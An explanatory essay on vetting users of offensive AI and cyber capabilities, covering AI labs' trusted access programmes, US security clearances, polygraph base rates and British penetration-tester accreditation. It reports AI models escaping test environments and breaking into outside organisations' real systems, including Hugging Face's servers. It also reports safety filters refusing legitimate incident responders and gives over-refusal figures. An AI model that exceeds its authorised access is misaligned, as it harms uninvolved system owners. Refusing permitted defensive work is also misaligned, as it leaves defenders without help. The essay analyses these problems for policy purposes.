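# Vetting individuals who may use dangerous AI or cyber capabilities

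## What has to be known about a user before granting access

Vetting means checking a person or organisation before, and sometimes during, access to something dangerous or secret. Governments vet the officials and contractors who handle classified information. Professional bodies examine penetration testers, who attack computer systems with the owners' permission to find weaknesses. In 2026, leading AI companies also began to vet some customers, because their strongest models had become so good at breaking into computer systems that the companies no longer wanted to offer that capability to everyone.

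Vetting schemes limit access to offensive cyber capabilities, meaning the knowledge, software or AI assistance needed to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Vetting is difficult partly because defenders as well as attackers need these capabilities.

### One exploit, two purposes

CVE-2016-5399 is a publicly catalogued flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. A PHP function called bzread() handled errors badly and could write data outside the memory reserved for it. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli et al., 2026) uses this flaw to distinguish three kinds of work. A security analysis explains what is wrong and where. A proof of concept triggers the fault, in this case by crashing PHP while a memory-checking tool monitors it. An exploit uses the fault to get something an attacker wants, and a public exploit for this flaw opens a remote shell, which is a command line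 on somebody else's server.

Defenders have good reason to write exploits, because the owner of a machine with many reported flaws may put off a repair until someone shows that a stranger could run commands on it. An intruder's exploit can be identical, line for line. Security professionals call such programs dual-use because they serve both protective and harmful purposes, often through the same actions.

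Nobody can tell from a request alone who is asking. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who plans to repair the code or from a thief who has a copy of it. Asking users to state their purpose does not help much, since anyone can type a false one. Saebo and colleagues tested the effect of a stated purpose on 50 tasks by adding a line of context to each request, for instance that the user was doing a lab assignment or a penetration test for a client. The responses of two models changed considerably, while those of the others hardly changed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra refused 54.5% of the risky requests without added context, but only 20.8% with the lab-assignment line. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request but became less willing to help with harmless ones.

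It is also hard to say how dangerous a given answer would be, whoever receives it. Saebo and colleagues had three security experts score how close each proof of concept would bring an attacker to a working attack. Any two experts agreed 82.4% of the time on whether a proof of concept was safe or risky.

### What changed in 2026

For a long time, writing a serious exploit was so difficult that few people could do it. Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, weakened this barrier. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model in the evening for a flaw that would let an outsider run code on a machine, and found a complete, working exploit the next morning. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, the earlier model Opus 4.6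 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to write exploits. The skill came with general progress in coding and reasoning, which Carlini and colleagues note also made the model better at repairing flaws.

Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected industry partners and open-source developers, under the name Project Glasswing. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) lists the model's skill at building exploits as one of the main reasons. This is a developer's account of its own product, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reached a similar view after its own trials. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a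 field where progress was already fast.

OpenAI began sorting users in February 2026 with a pilot that tied wider use of its models for security work to identity checks. OpenAI and Anthropic later extended their schemes. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported that Anthropic widened access with reduced safeguards in October. Johnson's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance* (2026) reported in November on a new OpenAI model for finding and patching flaws.

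Meanwhile, the models kept improving. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a December result in which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened imitation of a company network in every completed run. The newer model's median run cost $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human or AI team was responding to the attack, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The result is therefore much better evidence of what the companies are holding back than of what an ordinary customer can do or how a well-defended company would fare.

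Users who pass the checks may get a more permissive model rather than a more capable one. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it reserved for approved users, was "primarily trained to be more permissive on security-related tasks". The general model already had most of the skill, and approved users met fewer refusals. A later version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, did add training in specialised attack techniques.

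### Four questions about a user

If the request does not settle whether to grant access, a gatekeeper has to know four things about the user: who they are (identity), whether they will misuse the access (trustworthiness), whether they can handle it (competence), and whether they are allowed to use it on the particular system (authorisation). A person can meet any three of these criteria and still fail the fourth.

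A user's identity is the most basic thing to establish, because nearly every other check relies on a name. In July 2024 the security-training company KnowBe4 (2024) disclosed that it had hired a North Korean IT worker who was using the stolen identity of a US citizen. The company had held four video interviews, run a background check and compared his face with the photograph on his application, according to Axios' *North Korean workers infiltrate cyber industry* (2024). The photograph was a stock image that he had altered with AI tools. He was skilled, and the background check gave no reason to turn him down because it was run on the man whose identity he had stolen. KnowBe4 says that he breached none of its systems.

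Identity proofing, which establishes that an applicant is the real person they claim to be, happens once, but access lasts for months. A thief who takes over a verified account can use whatever access it has. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that since September 1, 2026, individual members of OpenAI's programme have had to log in with a credential stored on a physical device. This makes the account much harder to steal by phishing or with a captured password, though a member can still give the device to a friend.

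Trustworthiness is the likelihood that a person will not misuse access, whether through malice, pressure or carelessness. Suppose a penetration tester uses her real name, is skilled and has the client's signed permission, but sells one of the flaws she finds instead of reporting it. Checks of her identity, skill and authorization would not have caught her. A gatekeeper can only predict such conduct, based on a person's record and pressures such as debt. Government clearance investigations collect this kind of evidence.

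Competence is the skill to use a capability effectively without causing unintended damage. In a case from the early 2000s or earlier, someone at a chip factory inventoried the network with a ping sweep, a routine signal sent to every address to see which machines answer. The system that controlled fabrication froze, and the plant lost $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. The operator meant no harm but did not know that factory equipment may not tolerate a ping sweep. Another case from the same period was closer to carelessness. Consultants whom a gas utility had hired to test its office network strayed into a part connected to the pipeline controls, and the utility could not send gas for four hours. Professional examinations for testers exist partly to prevent such accidents. AI assistance makes competence harder to assume, because an engineer who gets a finished exploit from an AI has not had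 to learn what it may do to the target machine.

Authorisation is permission for a stated action on a stated system, given by someone entitled to give it. A researcher might suspect a flaw in a hospital's patient portal and test it under her own name so that she can warn the hospital. Even if she is honest and capable, she has entered the system without its owner's consent. The nearest documented case in recent AI work involves software. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models, during tests of their hacking skill, reached the internet and got into the real systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic knew whose models they were and had a legitimate reason for testing them, but none of the three owners had agreed to take part.

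A programme can collect the first three answers in advance because they stay true of a person for at least a while, but permission depends on the job. A tester can be authorised to attack one client's servers on Monday and have no right to attack another's on Tuesday, with no change in her file. OpenAI therefore still bans unauthorised testing by the users it trusts, but a ban is only a rule for users to follow. To know whether a user has permission, a company would have to look at each engagement.

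### Person, organisation, technology

Access rules can apply to a person, to their employer or to the technology itself. OpenAI used the first two when it expanded its cyber defence programme in April 2026. Individuals could verify their identity on a web page, and companies could ask an OpenAI representative for access for a whole team, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026).

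A gatekeeper who approves an individual learns something about that person, but not whether an employer supervises the work. If the gatekeeper approves an organisation instead, there is a contract and somebody to hold responsible, but the gatekeeper has to rely on the organisation's own hiring. Even a security company's hiring can fail, as it did when KnowBe4 hired an impostor.

Other restrictions apply to the technology itself. An export control requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology to foreign places or persons, so the need for a licence depends first on the item and then on the recipient. A safeguard classifier is software that screens requests to an AI model or the model's answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It can work without any information about the user. Most of the refusals that users of commercial models meet in security work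 seem to come from filters of this kind. Saebo and colleagues recorded 5,614 refusals from models kept on their makers' own servers, and 99.5% came from the provider's filter or from an automatic switch to another model. A trusted access programme relaxes restrictions on the technology for people or organisations that have passed a check.

How much vetting can achieve depends on where the model runs. Anyone with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, can run it on their own machines and retrain it to stop refusing requests, and the developer has no practical way to get the copy back. With hosted access, the company keeps the weights and customers send requests to its servers, so it can screen each request, link it to an account and close that account. A host can therefore reverse a decision to grant access, which would not be practical after a release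 of weights.

Even a company that hosts its own model has incomplete information about its users. OpenAI warned that it might place limits on its more permissive models when a customer's data are not retained or when requests arrive through another company's platform, because it then knows less about the user and the purpose. Help Net Security reports these limits as part of the April expansion.

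Open-weight models, which anyone can download, limit what vetting elsewhere can accomplish. AISI found that they lagged the best closed models in cyber skill by six to ten months in 2025, and later that the gap had narrowed. It cautioned that the later finding covered progress only up to February 2026 and did not predict whether open models would match the jump that came with Mythos Preview. The November 2026 results in *CyberDualEval* are not reassuring on that point. The three open-weight models refused between zero and ten of 1,290 requests, and they produced verified solutions to roughly 60% of the risky requests that the study could check.

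### The two errors and who pays for them

Vetting can fail in two ways. It can admit someone who goes on to misuse the access, which mainly harms the owners and users of the systems under attack, who had no part in the decision. It can also turn away a defender with a legitimate need, which harms first the defender and then everyone whose data the defender was protecting.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, ran into the second error in July 2026, after an autonomous AI agent system broke into its servers. Staff tried to use commercial models to read a log of more than 17,000 events, but this meant submitting real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". According to Fortune (2026), the models that refused were Anthropic's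 Opus and Fable. Staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own machines. The intruders turned out to be OpenAI's own models, which had broken out of a test, so the restrictions had hindered the victim but not the attacker.

How often models refuse legitimate requests depends on which requests count as legitimate. In Saebo and colleagues' *CyberDualEval*, five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the requests the study classed as safe. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, complied with 1.5% of a set of defenders' requests, while the version reserved for approved users complied with 95%. TechRadar could not verify either number. The same general model complied with about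 55% of the safe requests in *CyberDualEval*, so the two sets of requests must differ considerably. *CyberDualEval* also undercounts refusals of legitimate requests, because it treats every refusal to write an exploit as correct, even though penetration testers write exploits as part of their job.

A stricter check stops more misusers but also refuses more legitimate users, and because misusers are presumably rare among applicants, most of the people it refuses are legitimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 applicants in 10,000 intend harm, and that a check stops nine of them while wrongly refusing 5% of the rest. It refuses about 500 legitimate users, or about 55 for each misuser it stops. The check is worth having only if one misuser would do more damage than those 55 defenders would have prevented, excluding damage the misuser could have done with a downloaded model.

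## The United States security clearance

Governments have tried for decades to predict who will misuse access, and the security clearance is their most thorough method. A clearance is a government's finding that it can trust a person with classified information up to a given level, such as Secret or Top Secret. In February 2026, Alissa Czyz of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, testified that the US government relies on over four million people with clearances, according to the Subcommittee on Government Operations' *Hearing Wrap Up*.

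Suppose Linh Tran, a penetration tester in her late twenties, applies for a civilian job breaking into foreign networks for a US military cyber unit. The job requires a Top Secret clearance.

### From sponsorship to a decision

Linh cannot apply for a clearance on her own. The unit has to sponsor her, because the government clears people to fill particular jobs. If a contractor hired her instead, the company would also need a clearance and could not nominate itself, according to National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101*. A government contracting office or an already cleared contractor would have to show that the company needed classified information for a specific contract. An independent researcher without a sponsor cannot get a clearance, however trustworthy she is.

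Linh then fills in a long questionnaire about her homes, jobs, foreign relatives, debts, drug use and any criminal record, and names people who know her. Officials at five agencies said that applicants typically take three to ten days to complete it, according to GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025). The answers would be useful to a foreign intelligence service looking for people to recruit or blackmail. Two breaches at the government's personnel office in 2015 compromised vetting files on over 22 million people, according to Czyz's *Personnel Vetting* (2026).

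The level of clearance determines the depth of the investigation. Under the older five-tier system, a Secret clearance requires a Tier 3 investigation and a Top Secret clearance requires Tier 5. The government is now moving to three tiers (low, moderate and high), and Linh's job would fall into the high tier. The FBI became the first agency to investigate under the new standards in April 2026, and the others have until the end of September 2027, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials in charge of vetting reform.

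The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts about 95% of federal background investigations. In a case like Linh's, its staff compare her fingerprints with criminal records, obtain her credit history and confirm her education and past jobs. An investigator interviews her at length, then talks to former supervisors, neighbours and friends. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Security Executive Agent* page lists further directives on public social media posts and on the polygraph (lie detector), which intelligence agencies in particular use. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that DCSA is also trying to speed up checks with AI that makes what one official called "little tiny decisions" before a human looks at the result. The time saving in that title is the agency's own claim.

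Linh may be able to start work before the investigation ends. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80% of workers start on a preliminary determination, which rests on partial evidence such as a clean form, fingerprints and a few especially revealing checks. Preliminary determinations for high-risk positions took 24 days on average in spring 2026. Both numbers are rough because only about half of the agencies had supplied data for the previous quarter. An official called an adjudicator then reads the investigator's file and makes the final decision on whether the applicant is an acceptable risk. DCSA's adjudicators handle 85% of federal clearance decisions, according to DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025).

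### Thirteen guidelines and one applicant

Since June 2017, adjudicators across the executive branch have used one set of criteria, Security Executive Agent Directive 4. The Director of National Intelligence sets clearance policy as the Security Executive Agent. The directive, *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), has thirteen headings, each listing conditions that count against an applicant and conditions that can offset them.

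| Guideline | Example of a concern |
|---|---|
| A. Allegiance to the United States | Supporting sabotage or espionage against the country |
| B. Foreign influence | A relative abroad through whom a government could apply pressure |
| C. Foreign preference | Failing to report a foreign passport |
| D. Sexual behavior | Conduct that exposes the person to blackmail |
| E. Personal conduct | Lying on the questionnaire |
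| F. Financial considerations | Unpaid debts, or wealth with no known source |
| G. Alcohol consumption | Driving drunk or arriving at work drunk |
| H. Drug involvement and substance misuse | Illegal drug use |
| I. Psychological conditions | Refusing treatment for a condition that may impair judgment |
| J. Criminal conduct | A pattern of minor offences |
| K. Handling protected information | Storing secret files in an unauthorised place |
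| L. Outside activities | Working for a foreign organisation |
| M. Use of information technology | Entering a computer system without permission |

Guideline M matters a lot for hacking jobs because some talented applicants learned to hack by accessing systems without authorization. An adjudicator can discount unauthorized access if it happened long ago or under unusual circumstances.

Linh has no history of that kind, but three other things come up. Her grandmother and an uncle, who is a retired schoolteacher, live in Hanoi, and she calls them every month. In 2021 she lost her job and stopped paying a credit card, which left her owing $14,000. She agreed to a repayment plan a year later and still owes $5,000. She also used cannabis a few times a year until two years ago.

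Having foreign relatives does not by itself disqualify an applicant. Under Guideline B, the adjudicator considers whether Linh's contact with her relatives creates a heightened risk of pressure or divided loyalty, including what the relatives do and whether their country is known for targeting Americans to obtain secrets. A retired teacher is less worrying than a relative in the security services would be, but a government can put pressure on a teacher too, and monthly calls are too frequent to dismiss as casual. Linh's best argument is that her life and closest ties are in the United States, so an adjudicator can expect her to put American interests first if she ever has to choose.

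Linh's debt is easier to explain. Guideline F treats unpaid debts partly as a sign of poor self-control and partly as a source of temptation, because someone short of money is more likely to get it illegally. Two of the directive's mitigating conditions apply to Linh, since losing her job was largely beyond her control and her bank records show that she has kept to the repayment plan. If she had ignored the creditor until she applied for the new job, the repayments would be much weaker evidence of good character.

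If Linh still uses cannabis, she cannot get a clearance, because agencies may not grant one to a current unlawful user of a controlled substance, and there is no waiver. If she has stopped, the adjudicator looks at how long ago she used it and how often. She can strengthen her case by avoiding the people she used it with and by signing a statement that any future use would be grounds for revoking her clearance.

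The adjudicator then weighs these findings together under the directive's whole-person concept, which requires considering all reliable information about an applicant, favourable and unfavourable. The directive gives nine factors for judging any conduct: its seriousness, its circumstances, how frequent and recent it was, the person's age and maturity, whether it was voluntary, any rehabilitation, the motive, the potential for coercion, and the likelihood that it will happen again. The adjudicator does not score these factors. DCSA's *The Adjudicative Process* (2021) describes the aim as deciding whether somebody is "an acceptable security risk", which is a lower standard than posing no risk.

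Problems that look minor separately can be more serious together. A foreign intelligence officer who reached Linh through her uncle might offer to pay off her $5,000 debt. But she reported all three matters herself, two of them are in the past or nearly so, and neither the debt nor the drug use suggests a continuing pattern. An adjudicator could reasonably clear her, perhaps on condition that she submit regular financial statements until she pays off the debt. A more cautious adjudicator could reasonably refuse, because the directive requires adjudicators to resolve any doubt in favour of national security.

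Hiding the cannabis would have been a much worse mistake than using it. Refusing to answer investigators' questions fully and truthfully normally leads to an unfavourable decision under Guideline E. The process depends heavily on what applicants disclose, so a lie makes the evidence less reliable as well as damaging the applicant's reputation.

### Appeal and renewal

If the adjudicator refuses Linh a clearance, Executive Order 12968 of 1995 entitles her to a written explanation, as detailed as national security permits. She can request the documents behind the decision, hire a lawyer at her own expense and reply. She can then appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. Contractors' employees can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance,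 and courts have since been very reluctant to review the merits of a refusal.

A favourable decision is based on Linh's circumstances at the time, which can change later. For decades the government dealt with this by reinvestigating people with Top Secret clearances about every five years, which left plenty of time for someone to fall into debt or meet a foreign agent. At the end of June 2026 DCSA stopped offering these reinvestigations, with a few exceptions. It now relies on continuous vetting, which uses automated, ongoing record checks on people who already have access. Clearance holders must also report certain events themselves, such as foreign contacts.

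Continuous vetting can detect an arrest in days rather than years, but someone still has to investigate it. According to Czyz, alerts needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to over 100,000 in the third quarter of fiscal 2025. A year later, according to the Performance Accountability Council, the number of alerts that needed further investigation had tripled within one quarter, from 9,000 to 27,000. Some people with unresolved alerts continue to work in trusted positions, and employers have no reliable deadline for an answer.

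An inspector general reported in September 2026 that dozens of employees at the US immigration service had stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns (Newhouse, 2026, *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns*). The Department of Homeland Security disputes this, calling it "simply incorrect" to suggest that these employees held national security positions for years without appropriate vetting. If the inspector general is right, the failure came after the government had learned of the concerns, so more monitoring would not have fixed it.

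Record checks also miss anything that leaves no record. People with clearances have sold exploits, and if Linh sold one for cryptocurrency and was careful with the money, her credit file would look the same.

Britain's closest equivalent, Developed Vetting, covers people who need regular access to Top Secret material. Like the American clearance, it requires a sponsor. It combines criminal, credit and MI5 record checks with a close review of the applicant's finances. The main step is a long, intrusive interview with a vetting officer, who also speaks to referees. Developed Vetting does not routinely include polygraph screening, which is common in American intelligence agencies. Britain has traditionally relied on a formal review at least every seven years, with reports from the holder and line manager in between, whereas the United States has moved towards automated checks. An independent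 panel hears appeals from existing staff and contractors, but new applicants for government jobs generally cannot use it. Some penetration testing for the British government also requires clearance.

### What Linh still may not do

Linh's Top Secret clearance makes her eligible to see Top Secret information, but she may see a particular file only if she also has a need to know, meaning she needs it for an authorised government task. If she works on one country's telephone networks, she has no need to know about another country's submarines. A manager or the owner of the information decides each case, and computer permissions are supposed to enforce the decision.

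Supervisors do not always report warning signs about people who hold clearances. Jack Teixeira, a computer technician in the Air National Guard, held a valid Top Secret clearance while he posted classified documents in an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. The Air Force Inspector General found that supervisors had noticed him looking at intelligence he did not need for his job and that some of them had failed to report it properly. A working need-to-know rule would have limited the damage even if nobody had predicted that he would leak.

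The clearance process also does not test Linh's skill. Adjudicators do not ask her to write an exploit or to show that she can avoid crashing a hospital's computers on the same network as her target. The US military handles skill separately, through training, work-role qualifications and supervised practice on the job.

Each operation also needs its own legal basis. A federal agent who wants to search a suspect's computer remotely generally needs a warrant from a judge, while military cyber operations need authority through the chain of command and covert action needs a written presidential finding. US anti-hacking law makes an exception for lawfully authorised investigative and intelligence work, but not for clearance holders as such. If Linh hacked a foreign ministry on her own initiative, her Top Secret clearance would not be a legal defence.

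### Speed, and what the government measures

Published waiting times differ because they cover different people and some leave out the slowest tenth of cases. Across all agencies, Czyz gives an average of 206 days for an initial Top Secret clearance in early 2025, against a goal of 114. The Performance Accountability Council reports a substantial improvement over the following year. Contractors wait longer, according to *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances. The ClearanceJobs report on a later meeting with DCSA gives the first averages for all contractor cases.

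| Group and period | Cases counted | Top Secret or high risk | Secret or moderate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agencies, January to March 2025 | Fastest 90% | 206 days | 122 days |
| All agencies, January to March 2026 | Fastest 90% | 148 days | 85 days |
| Contractors, October to December 2025 | Fastest 90% | 227 days | 156 days |
| Contractors, mid-2026 | All | 243 days | 197 days |

The differences of 16 and 41 days between the last two rows don't measure growth in contractors' waits, because the final row includes slow cases that the row above it omits. In the 243-day average, starting the case took 20 days, the investigation 97 and the adjudication 126. Faster record checks, with or without AI, do little to shorten adjudication, the longest phase.

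Clearance delays hold up hiring for cyber defence. In September 2026, the US cyber defence agency CISA had roughly 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance while it was trying to rebuild its workforce (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). An eight-month wait is also long enough for AI models' capabilities to change considerably.

GAO checked 305 official clearance statistics from seven agencies for the spring of 2024 and found 63% of them inaccurate or incomplete. Of the timeliness statistics, 86% were wrong, mostly because DCSA had removed the slowest cases separately at each phase instead of once for the whole process. That made the process look faster than it was from 2020 to 2024. DCSA has since corrected the method, but in July 2026 GAO wrote that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had still not addressed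 the reliability of its data. The two progress reports for spring 2026 also give different figures for DCSA's inventory of cases, 121,000 in one and over 152,000 in the other.

Officials began the reform in 2018 and planned to finish by the end of fiscal 2026, but have postponed completion to the end of fiscal 2028, largely because of trouble with a new computer system. The Defense Department spent $2.4 billion on that system and the older ones through fiscal 2024 and expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031, according to Czyz. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) reports that the Director of National Intelligence's office had implemented one of the 14 recommendations that GAO made priorities in May 2025.

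A more basic weakness is that these data are of little help in judging whether clearances go to the right people. Officials told GAO that, apart from timeliness, they did not use the data they collected to assess progress towards their goals. Neither of the council's spring 2026 reports gives a total for denials or revocations. A total would show how selective the process is but not how accurate, because nobody learns what rejected applicants would have done with access.

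### People who spied while cleared

The best evidence on failures comes from people whom investigators caught. Katherine Herbig's *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), a study for the Defense Department, examined 173 Americans involved in espionage between 1947 and 2007. Most of those who began after 1990 held a security clearance, though 37% did not. About two thirds of the post-1990 group volunteered to spy rather than being recruited by a foreign service.

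These numbers don't measure how well clearances work. Spies need access to secrets, which clearance holders have, so we would expect many spies to hold clearances even if the process rejected nearly everyone dangerous. The study also leaves out spies who were never caught. Individual cases can still show when a check might have helped.

Aldrich Ames began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, when he was short of money and had worked for the CIA for more than twenty years. Screening at hiring could not have detected a crime he had not yet considered. Later checks had a better chance of catching him because he paid cash for a $540,000 house on a government salary, but he passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991 and remained free until 1994. Initial screening missed Ana Montes, who had already agreed to help Cuba when the Defense Intelligence Agency hired her in 1985. She worked there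 until her arrest in 2001.

A clearance also makes its holder a more attractive target. According to Mondaq's *Defense Counterintelligence And Security Agency Report Reveals Threats To U.S. Cleared Industry*, cleared experts were the main targets of foreign collection efforts against US contractors in DCSA's latest threat report, accounting for 28% of incidents. DCSA identified about 2,900 such incidents in fiscal 2025. Linh may therefore come under more pressure after she gets her clearance than during the investigation.

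### Why rare spies are hard to find

Spies are so rare among people with clearances that even a fairly accurate test performs badly. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a report by the National Research Council of the US science academies, illustrates this with a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, who all take a polygraph test.

Let *p* be the proportion of spies, *s* the proportion of spies whom the test flags, and *f* the proportion of loyal employees whom it wrongly flags. The probability that a flagged employee is a spy is then:

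*P*(spy | flagged) = *ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

In the council's first version, examiners set the test to catch 80% of spies. It flags 8 spies and misses 2, but it also flags 1,598 of the 9,990 loyal employees, or about 16%. With *p* = 0.001, *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.16, the formula gives about 0.005, which means that about one in 200 flagged employees is a spy.

Examiners can make the test less sensitive to spare innocent people. In the second version, the test wrongly flags only 39 loyal employees, but it catches only 2 of the 10 spies. About 95% of the people it flags are still innocent. For half of the flagged employees to be spies, a test that caught 8 of the 10 could wrongly flag only 8 loyal employees in the whole workforce.

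The council considered real screening likely to be less accurate than tests about a specific incident, because an examiner who asks whether someone has ever mishandled secrets does not know what event to look for. One response is to treat a flag only as a reason to investigate further. US policy partly does this: the Security Executive Agent's guidelines bar agencies from acting against someone solely because of an examiner's reading of the polygraph charts. But investigators must still examine 1,606 people to find 8 spies, and they need evidence good enough to distinguish the spies from the others.

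The calculation also applies to ordinary background checks. Many honest people have old debts or relatives abroad, so neither fact is strong evidence against Linh, even if both are more common among spies.

Defenders of screening reply that it does more than catch spies. A person who expects a polygraph or a credit check may decide not to apply, or may resist temptation later, and the council's table would not show this. Examiners also obtain confessions from people who believe the polygraph works. The council accepted that screening could have these effects but found little direct evidence of their size. It also warned that overconfidence in the polygraph could endanger security, for instance if an agency relaxed other precautions around employees who had passed.

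I find the deterrence argument plausible for an impulsive thief but much weaker for someone like Montes, who already had the support of a foreign intelligence service when she joined.

 

Vetting also deters people who should be cleared. The Performance Accountability Council concedes that many otherwise qualified candidates have given up on government work rather than go through it. A skilled tester with an old debt and a private-sector offer has more reason to withdraw than a spy whose employer pays her while she waits.

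## Accreditation of penetration testers: the British CHECK and CREST schemes

British schemes examine penetration testers and inspect the firms they work for, giving clients evidence that a tester can break into a computer without damaging it. A security clearance does not provide that evidence. A professional body accredits firms that meet its standard. Individual testers earn certifications, usually by passing an examination, and keep them when they change jobs.

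British law does not require penetration testers to hold CHECK or CREST accreditation. Anyone may sell penetration tests to a private company, provided that the owner of the systems gives permission. But many customers ask for accreditation because they often cannot tell a thorough test from a careless one, since both may produce a report that lists few problems. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, runs CHECK for government departments, other public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure (NCSC, *CHECK penetration testing*).

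### What a firm must show to join CHECK

To join CHECK, a firm has to submit two recent test reports written by the person who would lead its teams, according to The Cyber Scheme, a body that examines testers. The firm also needs a Cyber Essentials Plus certificate, which involves a technical audit of basic security, for every system that holds customers' data. A firm that tests the computers on which a government department stores benefit claims, for example, will end up with a list of the department's weaknesses, which anyone who broke into the firm could use to attack the department.

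NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) requires the firm to name a service owner, accountable to NCSC for the whole service, and a technical lead, accountable for the quality of tests and reports. The firm's contract with the department must let the firm give NCSC a copy of the report, and the technical lead must act on NCSC's comments. NCSC can therefore judge the firm's real work as well as its staff's exam results. The firm must also carry out CHECK tests regularly to remain a member.

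The rules also cover the test itself. The firm and the department first agree which systems are in scope, which threats matter and how long the work will take. The firm must explain its tools, so that the department knows they are safe and come from trusted sources, and must warn that no test is free of risk. If the department considers a server too fragile to attack, the testers must assess it some other way, for instance by comparing its software version with lists of known flaws. Afterwards they remove whatever they left on the department's machines, as far as they can.

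Under a 2024 NCSC rule, testers may use automated scanners but may not rely heavily on them without interpreting the results enough. The rule has become more relevant now that AI models can find flaws. A firm that passed on a model's findings without working out what they meant for the department would presumably break it.

### Who may join the team

Everyone on a CHECK team must be registered with NCSC as a team member or team leader. Both roles require a professional title from the UK Cyber Security Council, which the government helped set up in 2021 to oversee the profession. Members need the Practitioner title, and leaders need at least the next title up, Principal. These titles replaced a simpler system in which testers qualified by passing an approved exam. Leaders had to switch by March 2025 and members by March 2026, according to CREST's *CHECK Team Leader and Member requirements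 are changing*.

The title still requires an exam. CREST, a non-profit body founded in 2006, is one of the organisations the Council licenses to assess applicants. A Practitioner who applies through CREST needs its Registered Penetration Tester certificate (CRT) or an approved equivalent, and a Principal needs one of its two Certified Tester certificates (CCT), for infrastructure or for web applications. The Cyber Scheme's *Application guide* lists that body's own exams as alternatives. Applicants also submit evidence of other professional abilities and a recommendation from an employer. Since May 2026, CREST has charged £560 plus tax if the applicant's firm is a member and £800 if it is not.

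To keep their titles, testers must pass a recognised technical exam and complete 75 hours of professional development every three years, according to CREST's *NCSC (CHECK)*. However, the UK Cyber Security Council's *UK CSC update on UK CSC Professional Registration and Re-Validation Requirements* (2025) described the professional development rules as mandatory but still in preparation.

Every team member and leader must also hold at least SC (Security Check) clearance, a level below Developed Vetting. SC relies mainly on record checks and normally involves no interview but, like Developed Vetting, it requires a sponsor.

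Each test has one team leader, who is responsible for the team's behaviour, actions and advice and must be available to the customer throughout. The leader must hold the qualification for that type of test, so a specialist in web applications cannot lead a test of network infrastructure. Leaders must also be permanent employees, and no CHECK tester may do CHECK work for two firms at once.

A CHECK test produces evidence on all four questions about a user. The exam centre checks the tester's identity documents, the clearance covers her record, the exam covers her skill, and the scoping meeting settles what she may attack. Most of this evidence does not apply outside the test. If she looks for flaws on her own laptop at the weekend, she still has her certificate but no team leader or agreed scope. An AI company that relied on the certificate would learn about her skill but little about what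 she planned to do.

### CREST's approval of firms and people

CREST accredits testing firms in many countries, mostly for private customers. It reviews a firm's policies, procedures and testing methods, and relies on the firm to train staff to follow them. For a long time it did not tie accreditation to individual employees' skills, because it wanted workers and contractors to move easily between firms. In *The evolution of the CREST Accreditation process*, Meaker (2022) explained on CREST's behalf that the number of accredited firms had grown while CREST's knowledge of their workforces had shrunk. CREST planned to collect more data about skills and add higher tiers of accreditation, but had no plans to make measured skill a condition of basic accreditation.

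CREST's certificates for individuals are a better guide to skill than a firm's accreditation, so a buyer should ask who will do the work. A newcomer starts with the Practitioner Security Analyst exam, which tests knowledge, and can then take the CRT. CREST says the CRT indicates at least three years' experience and the harder CCT indicates five or six. CREST also awards a higher certificate to people who manage simulated attacks, based on multiple-choice, long-form and scenario papers.

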